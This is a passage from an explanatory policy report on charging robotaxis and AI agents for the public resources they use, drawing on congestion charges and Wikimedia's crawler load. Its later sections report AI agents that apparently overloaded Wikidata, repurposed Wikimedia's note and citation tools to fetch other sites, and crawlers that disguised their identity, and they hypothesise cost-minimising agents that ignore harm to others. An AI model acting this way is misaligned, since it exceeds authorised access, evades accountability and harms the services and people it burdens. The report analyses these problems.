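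An operator that pays for its grid connection has a reason to spread out its charging or install batteries. In California, though, the operator may not have to pay the full cost. A 2020 state law requires the large private utilities to provide the wires and transformers on their side of the meter for most commercial charging stations, and to recover the cost from all their customers. The law encourages people to switch to electric vehicles, but it can also leave households paying part of the cost of connecting a robotaxi depot.

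Those households would also bear the loss if the operator left. Suppose a utility spends $2 million on equipment that should last 20 years, and the depot closes after five. The utility would still have $1.5 million to recover. A regulator could require operators of large depots to sign an agreement to pay that balance, minus whatever the utility recovers by using the equipment for other customers.

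## Checking who ends up paying and whether traffic changes

Once a charge begins, a city has to find out how much of it the operator adds to fares and whether traffic changes. This means tracking fares, trips, empty miles and speeds, and comparing them with what would have happened without the charge. The evidence below comes from charges on cars with human drivers.

### How passengers and the operator share a charge

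Pass-through is the share of a charge that reaches passengers as higher fares. Suppose robotaxis make 10,000 trips a day in a city that introduces a charge of $1 a trip. For each $1 that the fare rises, passengers take 400 fewer trips. For each $1 less that the operator keeps from a trip, it offers 1,200 fewer. The fare rises by 75 cents, because that is where the two sides match again. Passengers take 300 fewer trips, and the operator, which now keeps 25 cents less, offers 300 fewer. In general,

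pass-through = operator's response / (operator's response + passengers' response)

which here is 1,200/1,600, or 75 percent. The split changes with the alternatives that each side has:

| Situation | Trips passengers give up per $1 | Trips the operator withdraws per $1 | Fare increase | Trips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 400 | 1,200 | 75 cents | 300 |
| Passengers have a good train service | 1,200 | 1,200 | 50 cents | 600 |
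| Operator can easily move cars to another city | 400 | 3,600 | 90 cents | 360 |

A city can therefore expect the operator to bear more of the charge if the city has good transit, and passengers to bear more if the operator could easily leave.

### When no driver's pay can absorb part of it

A ride-hailing company with human drivers can cover part of a charge by paying them less. Some drivers then work fewer hours, fewer cars are available and fares go up again. A robotaxi operator has no drivers, so the money has to come mainly from its passengers or its profit.

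In the first few weeks, most of the charge may come out of the operator's profit. The operator already owns the cars and saves little by parking them. If its fares were already as high as they could go without leaving cars idle, it would gain nothing by raising them. A fleet cap that keeps cars scarce can make this last longer. Without a cap, the operator can buy fewer cars or send some elsewhere, and fares then rise.

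How much of a charge riders end up paying also depends on competition and fixed costs. The fleet in the earlier example of fare rules had fixed costs of $1,600 a morning. If the city charged it $1 a ride, it would raise its fare by 50 cents if it were a monopoly. If it only broke even, it would have to raise its fare by $1.44, more than the charge itself, because fewer riders would be left to cover the fixed costs. Pass-through could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 144 percent in the same city, so officials have to measure it.

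### Chicago's downtown surcharge

Until January 2020, Chicago charged ride-hailing companies 72 cents a trip. It then raised the charge, which taxis did not pay, to $3 for a solo ride that started or ended downtown on a weekday between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and set lower rates for shared rides and for the rest of the city.

*The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes* (Leccese, 2025) uses the city's records of every trip to compare the change in ride-hailing around January 6, 2020, when a new charge took effect, with the change around the same Monday a year earlier. Ride-hailing changes after the winter holidays every year, so comparing January with December alone would be misleading. The study covers six weeks before the charge and seven weeks after it, ending in February, before the pandemic reduced travel.

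| Weekday ride | Change in charge | Change in fare | Change in trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, downtown | +$2.28 | +12.3% | −10.6% |
| Shared, downtown | +$0.53 | +5.7% | +25.6% |
| Solo, elsewhere | +$0.53 | +3.3% | −14% |
| Shared, elsewhere | −$0.07 | +1.8% | No clear change |

Passengers paid the whole charge. Leccese estimates that pass-through, the increase in what passengers paid as a share of the charge, was 104 percent downtown (margin of error 93 to 116) and 124 percent elsewhere (99 to 149). In a perfectly competitive market, pass-through should have been below 83 percent. It may have been higher because drivers quit or worked less as trips fell, or because the companies set the prices of solo and shared rides together. Leccese cannot separate these explanations because the city's data does not identify drivers.

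Before the change, downtown passengers took about ten solo rides for each shared one, so the growth in sharing replaced only about a quarter of the lost solo rides. Taxis gained no measurable business, even though the surcharge made many downtown Uber and Lyft rides more expensive than a taxi.

Traffic improved slightly. Ride-hailing trips within the central business district sped up by about 8 percent, or almost 1 mile an hour, which saved 51 seconds on an average trip. Leccese values that time at 19 cents, far less than the $2.28 increase in the charge. The comparison somewhat understates the surcharge's benefits, because bus passengers and other drivers also saved time that Leccese could not count.

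Seven weeks is too short to show whether people moved, bought cars or got used to the price. The pandemic also makes it hard to judge the revenue, which the city had expected to be about $40 million a year. Another test is possible because Chicago cut the downtown surcharge on solo rides from $1.75 to $1.50 in January 2025 and extended it to weekends, according to the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Provider (TNP) Trip Taxes & Fees*. If weekday fares fell by less than about 25 cents, the companies kept some of the cut.

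### New York's congestion charge

New York's congestion charge began on January 5, 2025, and three measurements of its effect on traffic speed differ. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) found that traffic in the zone moved 11 percent faster than it would have without the charge. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's transit and collects the toll, reports a gain of 4.6 percent in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a watchdog group, found a gain of 1 percent in a presentation for the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026).

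The three figures measure different things. Schmidt compared 2025 with 2024 using taxi and ride-hailing trips that stayed inside the zone. The MTA compared the same years but included the highways along the rivers, where drivers pay no toll. Neither comparison shows what traffic would have been in 2025 without a toll. Cook and colleagues estimated this using a "synthetic" New York, a weighted mix of other cities whose traffic had risen and fallen with New York's before the toll. Their first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), used Google Maps data for Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, and estimated a gain of 15 percent after two months, which the 11 percent estimate later replaced. This design is the strongest of the three, but its estimate would be wrong if something besides the toll had changed traffic in New York alone.

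Comparing the zone with nearby streets is riskier, because the toll changes traffic on both sides of the boundary. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) made this comparison within Manhattan and estimated that traffic fell by 40 percent, but acknowledged that the true figure might be closer to the 20 percent seen in Stockholm. Both figures are well above the 11 percent drop in entering vehicles that the MTA counted from January through October. The MTA measured that drop against October counts from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the time of year.

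Most of the drivers who gained from congestion pricing did not pay the charge. Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs* reports that drivers who stay out of the zone save about eight seconds a trip, but 461,000 hours a week in total. A city that measured speeds only inside its charging zone would miss these gains.

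It is harder to tell what happened to the missing car trips. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that people may have switched to transit or stopped coming, and that the lighter traffic would be less of a success if they had stopped coming. Subway trips into the zone rose 9 percent, but ridership was already growing. Cook and colleagues found little effect on consumer spending or the number of people walking around, which suggests that few people stayed away.

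The toll has clearly raised money. The MTA collected $578 million in 2025, according to Schmidt.

### New York's charge on taxis and ride-hailing

New York's results for private cars are weak evidence about fleets, because fleet passengers pay a per-trip charge that doesn't vary by hour (75 cents in a taxi and $1.50 in an Uber or Lyft). Drivers of private cars pay 75 percent less overnight, and the MTA found that some now arrive just before 5 a.m. or just after 9 p.m. to get the lower rate. Taxis and ride-hailing cars did not shift their hours, as one would expect with a constant charge.

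Schmidt found that Uber and Lyft trips fell by 6 percent in 2025 while taxi trips rose by 13 percent, which left the total almost unchanged. The new charge probably explains little of either change. *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) assumes that the average Uber or Lyft fare is $40 and that a 1 percent increase in price reduces trips by 0.6 percent. On those assumptions, the $1.50 charge would cut Uber and Lyft trips by about 2 percent. Taxi trips grew even though the 75-cent charge should have reduced them slightly.

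These counts don't measure pass-through or sharing. A $1.50 line on a receipt doesn't prove that the passenger bears the charge, since the company can lower the rest of the fare. To find out, the city would have to compare the total price of similar trips before and after the charge began.

Ostrovsky and Yang argue that the charge on taxi and ride-hailing trips is far too low. A commuter's $9 covers a trip in and a trip out, or $4.50 each. They estimate that taxis and ride-hailing cars drive empty half the time, so equal treatment would mean charging $9 for each paid trip. Even with an older state surcharge included, the total is $4.25 for an Uber or Lyft ride and $3.25 for a taxi ride, still less than half of $9.

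Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst who spoke at the same event as Schmidt, said the low charge matters because these vehicles account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone. The charge may help explain why morning traffic sped up by 23 percent on the bridges and tunnels into the zone but much less inside it. Fewer commuters crossed the bridges, while taxis and Ubers kept circulating downtown.

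### São Paulo's charge by distance

São Paulo comes closest to charging a fleet by mileage. Since 2016 it has required ride-hailing companies to buy credits for the kilometers their cars drive, at a starting price of 10 centavos per kilometer. At that price, an 8-kilometer ride cost the company 80 centavos, then about 23 U.S. cents. The city can vary the price by time and place and offer discounts, such as for shared rides.

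The scheme shows that a large city can bill companies by distance and collect the revenue. Its effect on fares, sharing and speeds is much harder to measure. The charge began across the whole city at once, which left no untaxed area for comparison. Uber was also growing fast at the time, so comparing traffic before and after would mostly measure Uber's growth. At 23 cents a ride, any effect would probably have been small.

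A city that copies São Paulo should make sure that empty kilometers count.

### Would robotaxis respond the same way?

None of these studies covers a charge on robotaxis, and one reason to expect a different response is that robotaxi operators can make some changes faster than human drivers do. Leccese cites a study of Uber by Jonathan V. Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle, in which drivers took about eight weeks to adjust to a change in prices. A robotaxi operator can change overnight where its whole fleet waits. Changing the fleet's size takes longer, so a city should check the results after a month and again after a year or two.

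Robotaxis can also avoid a zone more easily, because an empty one has no driver or passenger whose time is wasted by a detour. Suppose a city charges 50 cents a mile downtown, and a robotaxi drops off a passenger half a mile inside the boundary and would normally drive 3 miles before its next pickup nearby. Driving those miles downtown costs the operator $1.50, but driving out, circling outside the zone for 2 miles and coming back costs only 50 cents. A city that counted only downtown miles would conclude that empty driving had fallen by two thirds, although the car still drove 3 miles.

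New York's charge instead sped up traffic on nearby roads, because commuters who gave up driving stopped using those roads too. But a robotaxi that waits outside the zone adds traffic there.

Passengers may also switch more readily than they did in Chicago, where taxis gained no riders. Ordering an Uber instead of a Waymo takes a few taps, and in some cities the same app offers both. If a city charges only robotaxis, it should track Uber and Lyft trips as closely as robotaxi trips.

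Komanoff proposes replacing New York's per-trip charges with a charge of 30 cents for each minute an Uber or Lyft spends in the zone and 15 cents for each minute a taxi does. His model predicts that this would raise the same revenue but speed up traffic by 6.4 percent instead of 4.3 percent. He suggests that Waymo and other autonomous fleets might be charged this way elsewhere. However, his model is of human-driven cars, and the gain in speed could be smaller if robotaxis spent the time between paid trips just outside the zone.

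### How a city could find out

San Francisco has already raised its tax on robotaxi rides once, when the discount for electric cars ended in January 2025. Comparing Waymo's fares and trips there with those in Los Angeles, which had no such change, would be a poor test of the tax's effects. Even if Waymo passed on the whole increase, it would have added only 26 cents to a $15 ride. Under Ostrovsky and Yang's assumption, that would have cut trips by about 1 percent, too little to detect while Waymo was growing so fast. Los Angeles is also a poor comparison because Waymo had opened to everyone there only in November 2024. And researchers can't learn from a tax on fares how an operator responds to a charge on empty miles.

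A new mileage charge would provide a better test if the city planned for it. The city should collect at least three months of data before the charge starts, including fares, trips, empty miles and waiting time inside and outside the zone. It should then compare the changes after the charge starts with those in similar cities where the same company operates without one. If the price of a 3-mile evening ride rises by 60 cents in the city with the charge and 20 cents in the others, the charge accounts for 40 cents of the increase. If the operator pays the city an average of 50 cents for such a ride, it is passing 80 percent of the charge on to riders.

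Because the operator's software can respond quickly, the city could also choose each week's charge at random from two rates. That would separate the effect of the charge from the growth of the fleet. It would show how the operator changes its routes and where its cars wait, but not how many cars it would buy if the higher rate were permanent.

### Which riders and neighborhoods pay

Chicago set a lower rate for shared rides partly to be fairer to poorer neighborhoods. Most requests for shared rides came from the South and West Sides, which have less transit and include some of the city's lower-income communities, according to *Can a New Tax on Uber and Lyft Rides in Chicago Change Commuting Habits?*, an article by the environmental group NRDC. Solo rides were more common in higher-income areas downtown and to the north, according to the Metropolitan Planning Council's *Lightfoot clears a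 path in Chicago by tackling ridehail congestion*.

Passengers who shared rides outside downtown benefited only briefly from the discount. The city cut its charge on those rides by 7 cents, but Leccese found that their average fare rose by about 22 cents. Fares fell at first and began to climb about five weeks later, perhaps because fewer drivers were working. A city can help particular riders more reliably by giving them a credit than by giving the company a lower rate.

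A mileage charge on robotaxis could raise a similar problem. At 7.5 cents a mile, the operator would owe about 53 cents for a 5-mile ride if the car also drives 2 empty miles, and about 83 cents if it drives 6. Charges would tend to be higher for rides in neighborhoods far from other customers, and some of those neighborhoods also have the worst bus service. A lower rate on quiet streets, where the extra miles delay few people, would reduce the burden while keeping the incentive to limit driving downtown.

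In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues found that trips to New York's toll zone became 8 to 9 percent faster from neighborhoods at every income level. Speeds on streets within the Bronx, however, fell by 2.5 percent. The $9 toll also takes a larger share of a low wage, even where trips speed up equally. New York halves the toll for low-income drivers after their first ten trips in a month.

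Some of the benefits go to people who don't drive. Ambulances near the edge of the zone reached patients roughly a minute sooner, according to *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026). Claims about cleaner air need more caution. The MTA announced in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) that pollution in the zone had fallen by 22 percent, but a more thorough study that August, the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), found that it had stayed the same or decreased slightly. The same was true in the lower-income neighborhoods where critics had feared that diverted trucks would make the air worse.

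New York's toll revenue supports $15 billion of transit projects, including signals, electric buses and a subway extension to East Harlem. Subway and bus passengers should gain the most from these, but only once the MTA has built them.

### Where San Francisco's money went

San Francisco's tax on ride-hailing and robotaxi rides has been in place long enough for the public to see how some of the money is being used. Of the $29.1 million that SFCTA had committed to street safety by December 2024, about $23.6 million, or 81 percent, went to quick projects that rely on paint, signs and signal timing. The other $5.5 million went to slowing traffic on residential streets.

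Both uses fit the purpose that voters approved. But a commitment to spend doesn't show that a crosswalk has been built. Another passage on the same SFCTA web page also gives different totals, with $22.9 million for the quick projects and $9.6 million for residential streets, about $3.4 million more combined. The two passages may cover different periods, but residents can't tell from the page which total is current.

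The neighborhoods that benefit may not be the ones with the most ride-hailing traffic. Residents have to apply for the residential measures, and the city then checks whether drivers are speeding. This check helps the city avoid spending money on streets that don't need it, but a dangerous street is never checked if nobody applies.

SFCTA's page doesn't itemize the half of the revenue that goes to the city's transit agency. That half is also harder to trace, because transit agencies combine money from many sources. If the tax gave the agency $6 million in a year and the city cut its own contribution by $6 million, passengers would get no extra service, even if the agency spent all the tax money on buses. An auditor would have to compare the agency's whole budget and its hours of bus service before and after the tax.

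## What the charges show about AI agents that share public resources

Four conditions make it possible to charge robotaxis, delivery robots and drones. Each machine has an identifiable operator, usually through a license plate, registration or permit. Someone can count its miles, trips or flights. The harm occurs at a specific place and time, such as a blocked bus lane at 5 p.m. Some level of government has authority over the space, though often it is not the city that wants to collect the charge.

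AI agents that exist only as software also use things that other people pay for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. AI companies also collect training data with crawlers, which are simpler programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Both agents and crawlers have put a load on Wikipedia's servers, so Wikipedia is a good test of the four conditions.

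### The load on Wikipedia's servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit that depends mainly on small donations, runs Wikipedia, a library of free images and a database of facts called Wikidata. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download the foundation's images and videos grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the growth came from programs collecting images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic.

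Bots cost more per page because they read pages that few people open. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centers around the world, so most readers get them from one nearby. A request for an obscure page has to travel to a core data center. By these figures, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach a core data center.

The harm from crawlers, like that from road traffic, also depends on when and where it occurs. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. Some connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Wikimedia builds its network to handle such surges, but crawlers had already taken part of the spare capacity.

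### Working out who sent a request

A web server can log every request it receives, so a website can count use without asking operators for data, which a city usually has to do. But the website can't bill an operator it can't identify. Programs label themselves, and Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". Some operators route their requests through home internet connections so that they look like requests from people, according to MediaWiki, the website for Wikimedia's software.

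If a site gives each anonymous visitor 100 free pages an hour, a company that spreads its crawler across 10,000 home connections can take a million pages an hour without paying for them. A robotaxi company has no comparably cheap way to disguise its fleet as family cars.

An outage in May 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify the operator. Heavy automated traffic overloaded the service that answers questions about Wikidata, and at the worst point half of all outside requests timed out. The outage lasted almost four days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Engineers searched a sample of one in 128 requests for the cause, but the sample missed one of the programs responsible. They found that program on the last day by reading the logs by hand. Meanwhile, the limits they had set also blocked legitimate users.

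In October, Wikimedia said that agents run by OpenAI had made hundreds of thousands of queries and had possibly contributed to the outage, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyze the activity. Wikimedia had still not said whether OpenAI ran the program that its engineers missed. It was clear, by contrast, whose cars were blocking the street after San Francisco's power outage.

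Even the company responsible may not know how much it is using. Petrillo and Müller report that several teams at one large company may collect the same data separately. A single bill for all the teams would give the company a reason to find out how much it uses in total.

### The power to refuse entry

A website owner can turn visitors away, which San Francisco can't do to a licensed robotaxi company. So the owner can also encourage operators of automated programs to identify themselves by offering them better access if they do. In March 2026, when about 33 percent of requests to Wikimedia's data interfaces were unidentified, the foundation announced low request limits for anonymous programs and higher ones for identified programs. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) directs the heaviest users to a paid service.

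Enforcing the limits is harder. Wikimedia could stop only about 30 percent of abusive requests, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Cities often have the opposite problem. They can see and tow a robotaxi, but state law may forbid them to charge it.

Blocking automated visitors can also harm the people a site exists to serve. During an attack in January 2026, an engineer's hasty block shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. In Techdirt, Tori Noble acknowledges that AI bots strain websites but warns that locking out automated visitors also hurts journalists, researchers and archives. A site could exempt these groups, as a city might exempt ambulances from a toll, but it would need a way to recognize them.

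Sometimes the site can reduce the load more cheaply, as Coase's argument about harm suggests. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB noted that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its image library for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request each file separately. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material that Wikimedia already offered in bulk, so a new download would solve only part of the problem.

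### Attempts to charge crawlers

Wikimedia Enterprise sells fast, reliable access to companies that use a lot of Wikimedia's content. In the year to June 2025 it had 13 commercial customers and earned $8.3 million, or 4 percent of the foundation's revenue, against expenses of $4.4 million. Its customers include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia*.

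Enterprise says its contracts have helped reduce scraping, the bulk copying of web pages, but gives no figure. Companies pay for better service and can avoid the charge by scraping the public site, just as robotaxis could avoid paying for good parking spaces if a city let them circle for free.

Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20 percent of the web, has tried to make payment harder to avoid. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). It also began a trial that lets site owners admit a crawler for free, block it or charge it for each request.

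Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains how a site can charge crawlers. The crawler signs each request with a secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against a public key that the crawler's owner has registered. If the crawler hasn't agreed to pay, it receives the price instead of the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. A crawler whose owner has no account gets nothing, so the owner has a reason to register, provided Cloudflare can tell that the visitor is a crawler.

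At launch, the system allowed only one price for a whole site. A crawler would therefore pay the same for an obscure page as for a popular one, even if the obscure page cost the site much more to deliver.

Cloudflare is now testing payment for use instead, in which an AI company pays each time a page appears in an answer. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because a company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. A charge per request resembles a mileage charge, while payment for use resembles a fare tax. The charge per request gives a crawler's owner a reason to fetch fewer pages. Payment for use reflects what a page is worth but doesn't make needless fetching more expensive. A charge per request would therefore do more to relieve Wikimedia's servers, while a newspaper that has lost readers to AI answers might earn more from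 payment for use.

A charge for server load wouldn't compensate volunteers for the use of their work. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, object that AI companies turn that work into proprietary models worth billions.

The charges also differ in who sets their terms. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) treats Cloudflare's scheme as a new phase of "data enclosure". A researcher whose program Cloudflare blocks has no vote on its rules, whereas voters can remove a city council that sets a bad road charge.

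### Why an agent uses whatever is free

An agent that minimizes its operator's costs counts only what the operator pays. If a resource is free, the agent will use more of it whenever doing so saves the operator any money, however much this harms others.

For example, circling costs the operator of an empty robotaxi less than downtown parking. Software that compares only the operator's costs will therefore keep the car moving, even if each hour of circling delays other drivers by $10 worth of time and parking would be cheaper overall once that delay is counted.

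The same thing can happen on a website. Suppose an agent must track 1,000 pages for 30 days, and 100 of them change each day. It can fetch every page daily, or keep a copy and use a list of changes to fetch only the new versions. The copy costs the operator $4 in storage and software. Each fetch costs the operator 0.01 cents and the website 0.05 cents.

| Method | Fetches | Operator's cost | Website's cost | Total |
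|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch every page daily | 30,000 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $18.00 |
| Keep a copy and fetch changes | 3,900 | $4.39 | $1.95 | $6.34 |

The agent fetches every page daily because that saves its operator $1.39, although it costs the website another $13.05. With a charge, the operator's cost becomes

operator's cost = its own expenses + charge per fetch × number of fetches

If the charge equals the website's cost per fetch, as Pigou's rule requires, the operator's cost equals the total in the last column, and the agent keeps a copy. In this example, a charge about a ninth as large would be enough to change the agent's choice.

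Conroy reports that more than half of crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed. This may be partly because crawlers can't tell in advance which pages have changed. Cloudflare is studying whether a signal that a page hasn't changed would reduce this traffic. Such a signal could help even without a charge.

Charging for one resource also gives an agent a reason to find another that is still free. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's agents tried to use Wikimedia's public note-taking tool to fetch other websites, and Wikimedia believes they edited a citation tool for a similar purpose. There is no evidence that they did this to save money, but a charge on page views alone would not have covered this activity, much as a downtown mileage charge does not cover robotaxis that circle just outside the boundary.

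### Identifiers and meters

Chan and colleagues propose linking an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, and compare this to license plates and vehicle registries. The system would verify someone's identity and then link it to the agent or its actions. The name wouldn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit.

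They also propose separate channels for agents, so that a website could measure and charge for agent traffic without slowing down human visitors. An operator can get around both ideas by removing identifying labels or sending its agent through the channel for humans. Identifiers also have little value until many websites recognize them.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) tries to make identities harder to fake. Its prototype uses biometric checks to verify the person operating an agent, and cryptographic proofs to show that nobody has swapped the agent's code. This could establish who ran an agent, but websites would still have to refuse agents without proof. Checking the code also doesn't show that the agent will behave well.

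### Markets for scarce resources

When agents want more of something than is available, a market could allocate it among them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They use "permeability" to mean how much such a market and the human economy affect each other. They argue for putting safeguards in place beforehand instead of relying on people to step in, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

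Suppose a public database can answer 1,000 difficult queries an hour and agents want to make 1,500. An auction would allocate the queries to the highest bidders, so a trading firm might outbid a medical researcher whose query mattered more. Tomašev and colleagues consider giving each user's agent the same starting budget, which would make the bidding fairer. But companies would then have a reason to invent users to get more budgets, so even this market would depend on a reliable way to verify identities.

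Some experiments suggest that agents can respond to scarcity without being told to trade. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating exchanged resources and negotiated access to opportunities. The shortage affected those agents directly, but an agent that never sees its operator's bill has no reason to economize unless the operator gives it a budget or includes the price in its instructions.

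### Liability

As of April 2026, no jurisdiction had created a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what someone authorized it to do.

Ordinary law can still apply. In 2000, a federal court in California ordered a company to stop crawling eBay's auction listings without permission, although its requests made up only about 1.5 percent of eBay's traffic. Three years later, the state's highest court held that such a claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system. Wikimedia could probably show harm from an outage like the one in May, but it would also have to prove who caused it.

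Damages that only cover the harm may be too low to deter offenders when most of them aren't caught. If a company saves $1,000 by scraping and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, it comes out ahead on average unless the penalty is at least $10,000.

An agent may also have several parties behind it, including the user who gave it a task, the business that offers it and the developer of the model. A website could bill the business, which could then recover the money from the others by contract, much as fuel companies pay the gasoline tax and recover it from drivers.

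### Harms that should not have a price

A price can make harmful behavior look like something people are entitled to buy. In a 2000 study, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed day-care centers in Israel that introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the fine ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

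The objection may apply even more directly to software, although software feels no guilt that a fine could remove. An agent instructed only to minimize costs will block a fire station if doing so costs $500 but saves $600.

Rules and prices can work together if the rules come first. Cloudflare's system applies a site's security and bot-blocking rules before it handles payment, so a blocked crawler can't pay for access. Wikimedia Enterprise reviews its paying customers for human rights risks. Wikipedia also requires approval for bots that edit, even if the company running them pays for bandwidth.

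A city can do the same by charging robotaxis to wait at ordinary curbs and forbidding them to wait outside a fire station. The penalty for breaking that rule, such as a suspended permit, has to cost the operator more than it could gain by breaking it. Otherwise, software that minimizes costs will treat the fine as another parking fee.
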